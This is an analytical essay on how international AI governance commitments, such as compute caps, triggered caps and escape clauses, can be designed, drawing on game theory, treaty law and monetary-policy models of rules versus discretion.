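# Rule-bound versus discretionary commitments in international AI governance

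## What makes a commitment rule-bound or discretionary

International AI governance is the body of treaties, declarations and voluntary pledges through which governments and AI companies try to manage dangers that cross borders. Many of these instruments contain promises of restraint, such as testing a model before releasing it, keeping training below a set amount of computing power, or stopping if a danger appears. A rule-bound commitment specifies in its text what the promiser must do and leaves little to later judgement, while a discretionary commitment lets the promiser decide later whether, when or how to act. Scholars of trade, alliances and arms control have argued for decades over which kind keeps states cooperating, and the debate now includes AI.

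The danger at issue comes from frontier AI, meaning models at or near the highest capability of the day. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, lists the risks that governments might want to reduce: AI systems acting on their own, with human extinction as the worst case; a breakdown of military deterrence; engineered pandemics; and rising unemployment. Baker observed in *International law and advanced AI* (2024) that such harm is unlikely to stop at the border of the country whose company built the model. The burden of restraint, however, falls on whoever holds back. A developer that spends an extra year on safety work may lose its market to one that doesn't, and a state that restrains its own developers may give a rival an economic or military lead. Finke describes a race among actors who wish, or claim to wish, to slow down but cannot because the others would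 overtake them. At the World Economic Forum in 2026, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, two leading developers, both favoured a slower pace but voiced concern about whether an international agreement was feasible.

### Why no one wants to hold back alone

Suppose two states must each choose whether to hold their developers back or let them race. If both hold back, each gets a payoff of 3. If both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. A state therefore gets a higher payoff by racing whatever its rival does, 5 instead of 3 if the rival holds back and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. So both race and end up with 1, although both would rather have 3. Game theorists call this the prisoner's dilemma. A bare promise to hold back does not solve it, because each side gains by breaking its word while the other keeps it. Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal (2001),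 in *The Rational Design of International Institutions*, call the strength of that temptation the enforcement problem.

If the state that races alone gets 2 instead of 5, because an unsafe model would hurt its maker too, the game becomes an assurance game. Each state now does best by holding back if it expects its rival to hold back (3 against 2), but still does best by racing if it expects its rival to race (1 against 0). Both want the cooperative outcome, and only doubt about the other keeps them from it, so a believable promise can be most of what they need, and checking matters more than punishing. Which game two governments are in depends a good deal on what they believe about the technology. A government faces a prisoner's dilemma if it thinks the winner of the race gets a safe and lasting lead, and an assurance game if it thinks the winner gets an uncontrollable machine. The two governments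 may disagree about this, which makes it even harder to choose the right kind of promise.

Repetition can sustain cooperation even in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the states play the original game indefinitely, and each holds back until the other races once, then races forever. A state that cheats gains 2 in that round (5 instead of 3) and loses 2 in every later round (1 instead of 3). The discount factor, δ, is the value today of a payoff of 1 in the next round. It lies between 0 and 1, and a patient state has a high δ. Holding back forever is worth 3/(1 − δ) and cheating is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ), so holding back is at least as good when δ is 1/2 or more. An agreement that passes this kind of test is self-enforcing, meaning that each party keeps it because it would lose more than it gained by breaking it. Koremenos and colleagues measure the severity of an enforcement problem by the lowest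 δ at which cooperation survives.

Verification, the means by which one party checks on another, also affects the threshold. If a breach stays hidden for two rounds, the cheater collects the extra payoff twice before the punishment starts, and with the same numbers the threshold rises from 0.5 to about 0.71. Some pairs of states could therefore sustain a cap with quick detection but not with slow detection, regardless of how the agreement is worded.

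The general result behind this, the folk theorem, shows that cooperation is possible in repeated games, but not which cooperative outcome the players will settle on. Koremenos and colleagues argue that quarrels over this choice deserve as much attention as cheating. In AI, Finke puts American models around seven months ahead of Chinese ones, and the leader and the follower are unlikely to prefer the same limit. The theorem also assumes that the players expect to keep dealing with one another. Koremenos and colleagues think that modern states interact often enough for cooperation to be feasible on most issues, but they set aside crises in which immediate incentives outweigh long-term ones. A race for a decisive technological lead may be such a crisis, because a breach that wins the race outright leaves no later round in which to punish it. Finke, who assumes that signatories can't shut down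 one another's computing, makes reputation the main reason to comply, but concedes that reputation is worth most if trade between states with and without advanced AI remains profitable, which is uncertain.

### Five features behind one contrast

People who compare international promises often ask whether a promise is "binding" or "flexible", as though one scale ran between the two. The most widely used attempt to do better comes from Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000), in *The Concept of Legalization*. They split the "hardness" of international law into three dimensions:

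- *Obligation*: the rule legally binds the parties, so that international law and its procedures govern their conduct under it.
- *Precision*: the rule defines unambiguously what it requires, allows or forbids.
- *Delegation*: the parties have given a third party, such as a court, authority to interpret and apply the rule, and possibly to make further rules.

Hard law scores high on obligation, delegation and precision, or at least on the first two. Soft law covers the many weaker combinations. The American–Soviet arms control treaties combined high obligation and high precision with almost no delegation. The competition rules of the early European Economic Community were legally binding but vague, with a strong court to apply them. Governments often choose softer forms when they disagree about the norm or want to protect their autonomy, and Abbott and colleagues do not claim that harder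 law is better. Vague wording is usually deliberate. Shaffer and Pollack note in *Hard Vs. Soft Law* (2010) that legal positivists tend to treat the difference between hard and soft law as binary rather than a matter of degree.

These dimensions need some rearranging to help identify which promises sustain restraint. Abbott and colleagues treat conditions and ways out only as things that weaken obligation, and they do not include duration as a dimension. Five features are worth distinguishing.

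**Legal force.** A promise is legally binding if it creates obligations under international or domestic law, whatever its content. Legal force is therefore separate from precision. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a Cold War accord on European security, was moderately precise but explicitly not binding. Article VI of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is binding, but it requires the parties to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on disarmament, which leaves them to decide nearly everything that matters.

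**Conditionality.** An unconditional commitment applies whatever happens and whatever others do, while a contingent one takes effect only when a stated event, the trigger, occurs. The event may be a fact about the world, such as a test result, or an act by another party, such as a breach. A trigger can also loosen a limit already in force. Finke distinguishes a *relaxation condition*, which raises the limit, from a *termination condition*, which permanently ends the agreement.

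**Duration.** Some commitments have no end date, and others expire unless the parties renew them. Koremenos and colleagues cite commodity agreements, which typically run for five to seven years before the parties must renegotiate. A short commitment can be strict while it lasts, but the parties have discretion over whether to renew it. Finke warns that developers who expect an AI limit to lapse could spend its last years preparing to surge.

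**Who decides what a commitment requires.** Lawyers contrast rules, such as a numerical speed limit, with standards, such as a ban on reckless driving. A community that writes a rule decides in advance which conduct is unacceptable, while a standard leaves that decision until the facts of a case are known. Within a country, courts usually make the later decision, but Abbott and colleagues point out that between countries, the governments whose conduct is in question most often make it themselves. Vagueness therefore weakens a treaty more than a statute. If a strong court interprets a vague treaty, however, the discretion belongs to the court rather than the states. Vagueness can also shrink over time. In a framework convention, the model that Villalobos and Maas examine for AI in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, states begin with underspecified obligations and add the specifics in later protocols.

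**Ease of exit.** A withdrawal clause lets a party leave an agreement, usually after giving notice. Most arms control agreements copy theirs from the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, under which a party may leave if it decides for itself that extraordinary events have "jeopardized the supreme interests of its country". An escape clause lets a party suspend an obligation temporarily without leaving. In Rosendorff and Milner's trade model, from *The optimal design of international trade institutions*, a government under unusual political pressure may deviate temporarily if it accepts a penalty that the parties agreed beforehand. Koremenos and colleagues class escape clauses as *adaptive* flexibility because they deal with a special case without changing the agreement. They class renegotiation and expiry as *transformative* flexibility because these open the agreement itself to change.

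### Contingency is not discretion

People confuse conditionality and discretion more often than any other two features, and Abbott and colleagues' scale of legal obligation encourages the mistake by ranking "contingent obligations and escape clauses" below unconditional duties. Their example of a contingent obligation is the United Nations climate convention, under which parties must act to limit greenhouse gases only after considering "their specific national and regional development priorities, objectives, and circumstances". That clause does soften the duty, because each government decides its own priorities.

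An if-then promise with an observable trigger is a rule. For example, parties might promise to stop training above a certain size if a model passes a named test. Once the result is in, nobody has anything left to decide, and an outsider with the text and the evidence could work out what each party must do today. Such a promise may well be stricter in practice than an unconditional promise to "exercise caution".

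If-then wording does not by itself make a commitment rule-bound. A trigger such as "should a serious risk arise" only moves the discretion from the duty to the condition. Discretion can also return if the state or company under the obligation runs the test or decides whether a result counts. A precise trigger encourages gaming. Finke expects companies with money at stake to try to meet the letter of a condition for relaxing a limit, whatever the condition's purpose, and expects others to work just as hard to keep the limit in place. Several frontier developers have written their own safety policies in if-then form, so these problems are already relevant.

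### One cap, four promises

Suppose two states, each home to frontier developers, want to set a limit, C, on training compute, the total amount of calculation used to train a model. Compute is a natural thing to limit because, as Baker notes, inspectors can count the chips that perform it, detect them, and keep them from a buyer. The two states could promise this limit to each other in at least four ways.

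- *The permanent cap*: "Neither state shall allow a training run larger than C." It has no conditions and no end date.
- *The triggered cap*: "If the agreed test shows that any model in either state can copy itself to outside computers and keep running there, neither state shall allow a training run larger than C."
- *The five-year cap*: "For five years neither state shall allow a training run larger than C. The limit then lapses unless both renew it."
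- *The discretionary cap*: "Each state shall take such measures as it deems necessary to keep training runs within safe limits." The phrasing resembles that of Article 5 of the NATO treaty, which leaves each ally to choose its own response to an attack on another.

Assume that all four stand in a ratified treaty and that none has a withdrawal clause.

| Form | Legal force | Conditionality | Duration | Who judges what is owed | Ease of exit |
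|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent cap | Binding | None | Unlimited | The number in the text settles it | Hard: default law only |
| Triggered cap | Binding | Test result | Unlimited once triggered | The text, plus whoever runs the test | Hard: default law only |
| Five-year cap | Binding | None within the term | Five years, renewable | The number in the text settles it | Free at expiry, hard before |
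| Discretionary cap | Binding | Each state's own view of necessity | Unlimited | Each state for itself | Hard in law, seldom needed |

Legal force is the same in all four rows. If the same sentences appeared in a joint declaration, the whole column would change to "not binding", and every other feature except exit would stay much the same. The last row shows why exit and discretion are partial substitutes. A state that regrets the discretionary cap has no reason to leave, because it can stay in and judge that little is necessary.

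The main argument for setting a number is that it protects a government against its own later change of mind. A promise that was best on the day of signing may no longer be best when it falls due, a problem economists call time inconsistency. However, C may turn out to be the wrong number, and a precise limit does not always restrain behavior more than a vague one. Abbott and colleagues observe that drivers who normally go at 50 miles an hour may slow down more for a sign reading "drive slowly" than for a limit of 55. Similarly, a frightened government might hold its developers well under C while bound only by the discretionary cap. A precise text can also contain precise loopholes. Abbott and colleagues still expect that vague wording will usually give governments room for self-serving interpretation, at least where no court has final authority over its meaning.

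### How a state leaves a treaty that is silent on leaving

Since none of the four texts has a withdrawal clause, the default rules decide how hard it is to get out. They stand in the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* of 1969. (The United States has signed the Convention and never ratified it, but treats much of it as customary law.)

Under Article 54, a treaty may end, or a party may leave, as the treaty's own provisions allow, or at any time if all the parties consent. The five-year cap therefore ends under its own terms on the day it lapses, and the two states can agree to drop the permanent cap at any time. Neither state can easily drop the permanent cap alone, because it has no provision on termination or withdrawal and so falls under Article 56. That article bars a party from leaving unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave, and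 even then the party must give at least twelve months' notice.

Article 62 lets a party withdraw from a treaty because of a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms their remaining obligations. A party whose own breach caused the change may not invoke it. Finke suggests that a compute agreement might meet these conditions if a state outside it gained a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members. This seems doubtful, because anyone negotiating a cap today would have that possibility in mind, and negotiators could hardly claim later that they did not foresee a change they had discussed. States that worry about outsiders would do better to include a withdrawal clause in the agreement.

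Finke recommends including a withdrawal clause with four months' notice if an outsider could realistically build frontier AI, and leaving the clause out if none could. The notice period is four months because the fastest frontier data centre to date took around that long to build, and members would need to stay ahead of a newcomer. On that reasoning, the Convention's default of twelve months would be too slow.

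By default, the permanent cap is also subject to Article 60, which lets one party to a two-party treaty terminate or suspend it if the other commits a material breach. The promise is therefore legally conditional on the other side's compliance, even if the text states no conditions, and the retaliation that sustains cooperation in the repeated game has a legal basis. Abbott and colleagues see such doctrines as reinforcing the duty as well as loosening it, because specifying which excuses are valid excludes all others.

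### What "sustaining cooperation" can mean

When states or developers share a danger but each could gain by racing ahead, which combinations of conditionality, duration, judgement and exit keep them restrained, and does legal force add anything? We can study this only if we define a commitment's form separately from its effects. Abbott and colleagues left compliance out of their definition of legalization so that researchers could investigate whether legalization improves compliance.

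The effects need separating too, because "sustain" can refer to four different things.

*Joining* is whether the parties that matter sign up and how much they commit to. A promise's depth is how far it moves them from what they would otherwise have done. The discretionary cap is easy to sign partly because it may not require them to change anything they do.

*Complying* means doing what the text requires. States would comply almost perfectly with the discretionary cap, since a state that judges for itself what is necessary can hardly violate it. High compliance may therefore reflect either a good agreement or one that requires very little.

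*Lasting* is whether the agreement stays in force. The five-year cap may expire after doing everything its drafters wanted, while an ignored treaty can stay in force indefinitely. Evidence about whether states join an agreement does not by itself show whether the agreement will last. Rosendorff and Milner make both claims about escape clauses, that they make trade agreements easier to reach and that they make them more durable.

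*Reducing the risk* is the purpose of any commitment, and it can fail even when the other three succeed. Both states might accept the permanent cap, comply with it fully and never withdraw. But Finke acknowledges that better training data and algorithms would keep making models below the limit more capable. In time, a training run smaller than C could produce the system the two governments meant to prevent.

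## Formal models of promises under temptation and surprise

A government may regret a promise because others' reliance on it has made breaking it profitable, or because something unforeseen happens. Economists and political scientists have built formal models of both problems. The older models have a single promiser, usually a central bank, and the later ones have two states that can each cheat the other.

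### Why a well-meaning promiser breaks its word

Until 1977, defenders of rules had no good answer to a simple argument for discretion, which Fischer (1988) describes in *Rules Versus Discretion in Monetary Policy*. If a certain rule would stabilise the economy, a policymaker with discretion could follow it and still change course when needed, so discretion seemed at least as good as any rule.

Kydland and Prescott (1977) showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* that discretionary policy is flawed because people act today on what they expect the government to do tomorrow. Suppose a government would rather have no houses on a flood plain, but would build dams to protect any that were there. People know this, so they build houses, and the government pays for the dams. If it could have ruled out dams in advance, nobody would have built there. Patents work the same way. Once an invention exists,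 society gains by letting everyone copy it, but a government that always allowed this would get few inventions.

In both cases the government does what is best at each date, given what has already happened, and ends up worse off than if it had bound itself. This is the time inconsistency of the permanent cap. It arises because nothing makes a later policymaker consider how expectations of its choices shaped what people did earlier. Kydland and Prescott stress that short-sightedness is not the cause, since their policymaker takes the whole future into account.

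Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, put this into a form that allows for reputation. A central bank dislikes inflation but gains when inflation is higher than people expected, because a surprise lowers unemployment and shrinks the real value of government debt. If we set the model's two weights to 1, the bank's cost in each period is ½π² − (π − πᵉ), where π is inflation and πᵉ is the inflation people expect. Three outcomes are possible:

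- The bank promises zero inflation and keeps its word, at a cost of 0.
- People believe the promise and the bank breaks it. Its best choice is π = 1, at a cost of −½, which is a gain.
- People see the temptation coming and expect π = 1. The bank's best choice is still π = 1, but now it surprises no one and pays ½.

The bank would like the second outcome, but it can't fool people systematically, so without a binding promise it gets the third.

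Reputation can partly replace a binding promise. Suppose that after a breach people expect the discretionary inflation rate for one period and then trust the bank again. If the bank breaks the ideal promise of zero inflation, it gains ½ now and loses ½ next period, which is worth only ½δ today. Since δ is below 1, the bank will break that promise. If it instead promises inflation of r, it gains ½(1 − r)² by breaking the promise and loses ½δ(1 − r²), so it keeps its word as long as r is at least (1 − δ)/(1 + δ), or about 0.18 when δ = 0.7. Similarly, a compute cap slightly looser than the ideal might be the tightest one that a government will keep.

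The length of the punishment matters a great deal. Barro and Gordon acknowledge that other equilibria have longer punishments. If people withdrew their trust forever, the bank would keep a promise of zero inflation at δ = 0.7.

### When surprises make a rule too rigid

So far the promiser has had no good reason to depart from the rule. Suppose now that a state has promised to keep to a compute cap. Let x be how far it departs from that promise and xᵉ how far others expect it to depart. Its competitive position is

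y = x − xᵉ + s.

Only an unexpected departure improves the state's position, because others have already adjusted to what they expect. The term s is a surprise, such as news about a competitor outside the agreement, with an average of zero and a variance of σ². The state would like y to equal k, its standing temptation, and its loss is

x² + λ(y − k)².

The first term is the danger created by departing from the cap. The second is the loss from missing the desired position, and λ is the weight the state gives it. We set λ = k = 1.

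Under the rule, the state always sets x = 0 and others expect this, so y = s. The loss is (s − 1)², which averages 1 + σ².

*Discretion.* The state sees s and then picks the x that minimises its loss, x = (xᵉ + 1 − s)/2. Others can't see s in advance but can work out the average x, so xᵉ = (xᵉ + 1)/2, which gives xᵉ = 1. The state therefore chooses x = 1 − s/2 and gets y = s/2. Its loss is 2(1 − s/2)², which averages 2 + σ²/2.

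The rule is better if 1 + σ² is less than 2 + σ²/2, which means σ² is below 2. For other values of λ and k, it is better if σ² is below (1 + λ)k². The rule therefore does better relative to discretion as the standing temptation grows, and worse as uncertainty grows. Orphanides (1999) similarly found, in a more realistic model of monetary policy, that if discretion brings useful flexibility, a rule is optimal only under certain circumstances.

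Under discretion the state departs by 1 − s/2. The −s/2 is a sensible response to news, but the 1 is wasted, because everyone expects it and it gains the state nothing. A third option is to promise to depart by exactly −s/2, which keeps the response and removes the waste. Its average loss is 1 + σ²/2, lower than under either the rigid rule or discretion whenever there is any uncertainty. *Inflationary Finance Under Discretion and Rules* (Barro 1982) distinguishes such fully contingent rules from simple rules, and discretion has an advantage in flexibility only over the simple ones.

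This is the best formal argument for if-then commitments, but it depends on two demanding conditions. The drafters must be able to describe s in advance, and others must be able to observe it afterwards. If only the promiser sees s, it can excuse any departure it wants to make by reporting a suitable surprise, and the contingent rule becomes discretion. *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural-Rate Model* (Barro and Gordon, 1981) describes discretion as the kind of rule that guarantees nothing about future behaviour, which is also true of a contingent rule whose condition others cannot observe.

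### Breaking a rule at a price

If nobody can write down every surprise in advance, the parties can attach a penalty to breaking the rule. Lohmann's 1992 model applies this idea to central banks. A government appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does, but keeps the right to dismiss the banker if it accepts a penalty. In ordinary times the penalty deters the government from doing so. In an extreme shock the government would accept the penalty, so the banker gives way to avoid dismissal.

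A simpler version, in which the state that makes the promise incurs a fixed penalty for overriding its own rule, fits the cap. Suppose the surprise s is zero in 80% of periods, −3 in 10% and +3 in 10%, so σ² is 1.8. The state keeps x = 0 unless it accepts the penalty, after which it may choose any x. Overriding reduces its loss by (xᵉ + 1 − s)²/2, before subtracting the penalty.

| Arrangement | Average loss |
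|---|---|
| Contingent rule, s visible to all | 1.90 |
| Rule with override at a price of 1, others expect restraint | 2.21 |
| Rule with override at a price of 3 | 2.68 |
| Rigid rule | 2.80 |
| Discretion | 2.90 |
| Rule with override at a price of 1, others expect frequent overrides | 4.03 |

When the penalty for overriding the rule is 1, the outcome depends on what others expect. If they expect restraint, the state overrides only after a surprise, and the arrangement works better than either the rigid rule or discretion. If they expect frequent overrides, keeping the rule puts the state at a disadvantage even in ordinary periods. It then overrides in those periods too, which confirms the expectation, and it repeatedly incurs the penalty without gaining anything. Currency pegs have the same weakness, since a government may devalue because investors distrust its peg, even if it would have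 defended the peg had they trusted it. A penalty of 3 is high enough to eliminate the bad outcome but leaves the state less flexibility.

The Bank of England once worked under a similar arrangement. The Bank Act of 1844 strictly limited how many banknotes it could issue without gold to back them. Fischer recounts that in several crises the Bank exceeded its legal limit in order to lend freely, and that Parliament usually indemnified it afterwards. The law had no override clause, but the need to ask Parliament for forgiveness was a kind of deterrent.

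A heavier penalty for breaking a commitment also discourages governments from making one. Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan (1992), in *How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule*, argue that the penalty for reneging is a key reason why policymakers avoid strong commitments. A government that isn't sure it can keep a strong commitment may prefer a weaker one, which carries a smaller penalty if abandoned. Some evidence suggests that real institutions fall between full commitment and pure discretion. Debortoli and Lakdawala (2016), in *How Credible Is the Federal Reserve?*, estimated a model in which the American central bank can commit to a plan but occasionally re-optimises and announces a new one. Their estimates reject both extremes.

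A breach is also weaker evidence of bad faith than it seems. *Credibility of Policies versus Credibility of Policymakers* separates trust in a promise from trust in the person who makes it, because even a tough policymaker may devalue the currency if unemployment gets high enough. A government that sincerely wanted an AI cap might also exceed it in an emergency. Partners who treated every breach as proof of bad faith would end some agreements that both sides still wanted.

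### Tying hands and sinking costs

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways in which leaders can make their word credible. A leader who *ties hands* creates a penalty that applies only if the leader later backs down, for example by making a public pledge that voters will punish the leader for breaking. A leader who *sinks costs* spends resources at the start, for example by mobilising troops, and cannot recover them whatever happens next. In the equilibria of Fearon's games, leaders who send either signal never bluff and always follow through when challenged.

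Only tied hands address time inconsistency directly. A government that spends heavily on safety research before signing a cap may persuade its partner that it cares about safety, but the money is spent whether or not it later breaches the cap, so the spending gives it no added reason to comply. A statute that fines domestic developers for exceeding the cap, or a pledge that the opposition will quote in the next election, makes a breach less attractive when the government is tempted. In the example above, sunk costs might convince others that k is small, but tied hands work even if k is large.

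Many real measures both sink costs and tie hands. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, notes that mobilisation costs money regardless of the outcome and also raises a state's chance of winning a war, which changes its later incentives. Once a signal has both effects, bluffing becomes possible again. If a state rebuilt its data centres so that foreign inspectors could monitor them, the rebuilding would be a sunk cost, and the monitoring would tie the state's hands for as long as the equipment stayed in place.

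### Where the comparison with central banks breaks down

The monetary models assume that the audience for a promise cannot cheat. Households and firms form expectations and sign contracts, but they have made no promise to the central bank. In an AI agreement, the audience is another state with its own AI developers. Its distrust makes a broken promise more damaging and may also lead it to start racing.

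Barro and Gordon also treat the central bank's aims as those of a typical citizen, so when the bank gives in to temptation, it harms the people it serves. A state that exceeds a compute cap takes the gain at home and shifts part of the danger onto foreigners, so its standing temptation is probably larger than the central bank's. A central bank that lets inflation rise can also bring it down again the next year, whereas if an AI developer trains a model whose weights then leak, no later restraint will recall it. The worked example, with its quadratic loss and surprises of known variance, does not account for irreversible errors of this kind.

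Time inconsistency still applies to international AI commitments, but how much a government will give up to keep its word depends on what the other side does, so the model needs a second player.

### Two states, one shock

Rosendorff and Milner's trade model builds on work by George Downs and David Rocke, which added domestic political uncertainty to a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The payoffs of the two-state AI game show how both arguments work.

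The payoffs are the same as before (3 each for mutual restraint, 1 each if both race, and 5 for a state that races alone while the other gets 0), and the discount factor is 0.7. In every round, each state has an independent 10% chance of a shock that raises its payoff for racing alone from 5 to 9. Both states see any shock before they choose. The shock might be a lobbying campaign by a state's developers, or a military crisis in which better AI would be unusually valuable.

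*A rigid pact* requires both states to hold back in every round, and one breach leads to racing forever. A state in a calm round gains 5 − 3 = 2 by cheating, and a shocked state gains 9 − 3 = 6. The future of the pact is worth at most 2 extra in every later round, or 2 × 0.7/0.3 = 4.67 today. So

2 < 4.67 < 6,

and a shocked state breaks the pact. The chance that at least one state is shocked in a given round is 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, so the first shock arrives after 1/0.19, or about 5.3, rounds on average. Both states know the pact won't last, which lowers the value of its future from 4.67 to 2.62. That still exceeds 2, so they hold back until the shock comes.

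More patient states could keep the rigid pact through every shock. Rosendorff and Milner's condition requires δ to exceed the largest temptation divided by the sum of that temptation and the gain from one round of cooperation. Here the threshold is 6/(6 + 2) = 0.75, compared with 0.5 in the game without shocks. A rare shock can therefore determine whether a state can make an unconditional promise.

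In Downs and Rocke's model, as Rosendorff and Milner describe it, domestic uncertainty leads states to agree on shorter punishments and accept less cooperation in return. The trade-off is easiest to see if each state knows only about its own shocks, so that its partner can't tell a shocked state from a greedy one. A calm state then gains 2 by racing if its partner holds back and 1 in the 10% of cases where its partner races too, for an expected gain of 1.9. It cheats if the punishment lasts one round, which loses it 1.25, but holds back if the punishment lasts two, which loses it 1.97. Shocked states still breach, but both sides return to cooperation two rounds later. Punishments can therefore be short, but below some minimum everyone cheats.

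*An escape clause* removes the punishment for a state that pays. Suppose either state may race for one round if it pays compensation c to the other, after which both go back to holding back. A state may use the clause without giving a reason. If both are shocked in the same round, both race and neither pays. The clause never reduces the states' combined payoff through the payment itself, since each is as likely to pay as to receive. The average payoff per round is therefore

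0.81 × 3 + 0.09 × (9 − c) + 0.09 × (0 + c) + 0.01 × 1 = 3.25.

That is 2.25 more than racing forever, so preserving the agreement is worth 2.25 × 0.7/0.3 = 5.25. The agreement survives if the following conditions hold.

- A calm state must not want to use the clause. Holding back gives 3 and escaping gives 5 − c, so c must be at least 2.
- A shocked state must prefer paying to walking out. It saves c by refusing to pay and loses 5.25, so c must be at most 5.25.
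- A shocked state must prefer the clause to holding back, so 9 − c must be at least 3. Any c up to 6 satisfies this.
- The partner must put up with it. It gets c by holding back and would get 1 by racing as well, so any c of 2 or more is enough, even before counting the loss of the agreement.
- If both are shocked, neither can credibly hold back, because the gain of 6 from racing alone exceeds 5.25. Each gets 1 for that round and the pact resumes.

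Compensation between 2 and 5.25 therefore keeps the agreement going indefinitely, whereas the same shocks destroy the rigid pact within a few rounds. If compensation is below 2, parties are tempted to use the clause constantly, and if it is above 5.25, the clause has no effect. Rosendorff and Milner call this a trade-off between rigidity and stability.

### How much the escape clause really explains

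Rosendorff and Milner's model differs from this example in three important ways. The penalty for using the escape clause is lost instead of going to the other state, each state sees only its own current shock, and shocks can be of any size. A state complies when the temptation is small and uses the clause when it is moderate. The largest temptations can end the agreement if the penalty is too high. Rosendorff and Milner conclude that, when there is political uncertainty, some agreement with an escape clause is always at least as good for both sides as one without.

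They also claim that a suitable penalty can sustain cooperation at any discount factor, however impatient the states are. But they count rounds in which a state uses the escape clause as cooperation, while conceding that no "true" cooperation takes place in them. Very impatient states could sustain an agreement only if the penalty for escape were so low that they used the clause most of the time, so the agreement would last but restrain hardly anyone.

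The history of trade fits the argument about penalties for using an escape clause fairly well. Under the postwar trade agreement known as GATT, exporters could demand compensation or retaliate if a government invoked the main escape clause. Governments did so 150 times between 1950 and 1994, but used the antidumping rules, which carried a lighter penalty, over two thousand times after 1970. Negotiators later reduced the penalty for using the escape clause. Under the World Trade Organization, exporters may not retaliate for the first three years that an escape measure is in effect. The penalty may not fully explain how often governments used the clause. Hansen and Prusa attributed the rarity of escape-clause petitions in the United States to their low chance of success, and Rosendorff and Milner reply that petitions fail because granting them carries a heavy penalty. Europe's Exchange Rate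 Mechanism is an example of too much rigidity. It allowed less adjustment as monetary union approached, and Britain and Italy left it in 1992.

Arms control treaties mostly lack escape clauses. Rosendorff and Milner suggest that the public and interest groups press governments less on arms than on trade, and that the military, which cares most, often helps to negotiate the terms. A compute cap would resemble arms control in the dangers it addresses but trade in its domestic politics, because the companies it restrained would have large commercial interests and strong reasons to lobby. If domestic pressure is what makes escape clauses useful, a compute cap would need an escape clause more than a missile treaty does.

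But escape clauses suit harms that money can repair, and some of the harms that motivate AI agreements aren't of that kind. In the example, a shocked state that races alone gets 9 and its partner gets 0, while mutual restraint yields a total of only 6. The shocked state can pay its partner 3, which is what the partner would have had under restraint, and still come out ahead. Lawyers call this efficient breach, a breach that leaves enough gain to pay for the damage. Now suppose the racing also endangers the partner, so that the partner gets −4 instead of 0. The total falls to 5, less than under restraint. The partner would need 7 to be made whole, but the shocked state won't pay more than the value of keeping the agreement, which has fallen to 4.41.

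### What each side can see

If both states can see shocks, the treaty can use a contingent rule with a trigger instead of a price. It could let a state race without paying in any round in which it has suffered a shock, and require its partner to hold back. The partner would gain only 1 by racing too and would lose 5.25, and a calm state couldn't use the clause because its partner would know that it was calm.

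When shocks are hidden, the free clause fails because a calm state would report a shock in every round. A priced clause still works, with almost the same range of compensation. A calm state no longer knows whether its partner will invoke the clause in the same round, which lowers the minimum compensation from 2 to 1.9 and leaves the maximum at 5.25. If the payment is lost instead of going to the partner, as in Rosendorff and Milner's model, the range narrows to between 1.9 and 4.26, because each use of the clause makes the agreement less valuable. The table shows the value of each arrangement to one state over all rounds.

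| Arrangement | Shocks visible to both? | Value to each state |
|---|---|---|
| Racing forever | Either | 3.3 |
| Rigid pact, permanent punishment | Yes | 7.1 |
| Rigid pact, permanent punishment | No | 8.5 |
| Pact with two rounds of punishment | No | 9.5 |
| Escape clause, penalty of 2 lost | No | 10.2 |
| Escape clause with compensation | Either | 10.8 |

The rigid pact does worse when shocks are visible than when they are hidden. A state that sees its partner's shock knows a breach is coming and races too, so each state gets a payoff of 1 in the last round of cooperation. If the shock were hidden, one of them would get 9.

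The choice between a trigger and a price therefore depends on who can observe the reason for an exception. A trigger could handle public AI shocks, such as a military attack or the release of a powerful model by a country outside the agreement. Other shocks would be nearly impossible to show to a partner, such as a secret intelligence estimate or the results of a developer's internal tests. In those cases a state would have to pay for the exception, and its willingness to pay would be the evidence that it really was under pressure.

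Neither device helps if a state can hide that it is racing. In every version above, both sides see at the end of each round who raced and whether a state that used the escape clause has paid the penalty. In Rosendorff and Milner's account, international institutions check that the penalty has been paid and tell the other members, but need no power to force payment. Under a compute cap, inspectors would have to be able to detect an oversized training run before they could judge a state's excuse for it.

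### How long the promise should last

Long horizons make agreements easier to enforce, because patient states have more to lose from a breach. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argues that they also make agreements harder to reach. In his model, states first bargain over the terms, and each side can hold out for better ones. They then face the problem of enforcement, modeled as a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The longer the two sides expect to live with the terms, the more reason each has to hold out for good ones.

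Suppose the two states can choose between two caps. One gives the first state 3.5 per round and the second state 2.5, and the other does the reverse. Until they agree, both race and get 1 per round. A state that accepts the worse cap now gets 2.5/(1 − δ). If it holds out for n rounds and then wins the better cap, it gets more as long as δⁿ is above 0.6. It will therefore wait at most one round for the other side to give in if δ = 0.7, but up to nine if δ = 0.95, even though a patient pair would find either cap much easier to enforce. Fearon thinks this account fits the early Cold War arms competition better than theories that consider only enforcement.

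Rosendorff and Milner reply that escape clauses reduce the problem, because a state that can suspend its obligations later has less at stake in the original terms. They also argue that states can't tell which terms will favour them if they don't know who will suffer future shocks. This second point depends on their assumption that the two countries are identical. If one is ahead in AI and the other behind, each already knows a good deal about which cap would suit it. Rosendorff and Milner acknowledge that unequal countries would also disagree about the penalty for using the escape clause. A government that industry captures easily would want a low penalty, while one that can resist such pressure would want a high one.

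A fixed term is another way to lower the stakes. In the example, winning the better cap forever is worth 20 to a state with δ = 0.95, but winning it for five rounds is worth only about 4.5. Fixed terms also let states learn, as Koremenos (2001) argues in *Loosening the Ties that Bind*. In her model, the parties find out how an agreement divides the gains only by living under it. The more uncertain they are about this at first, the more likely they are to limit the agreement's duration and plan to renegotiate. She finds the same kind of uncertainty among the parties to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, who chose the solution her model predicts.

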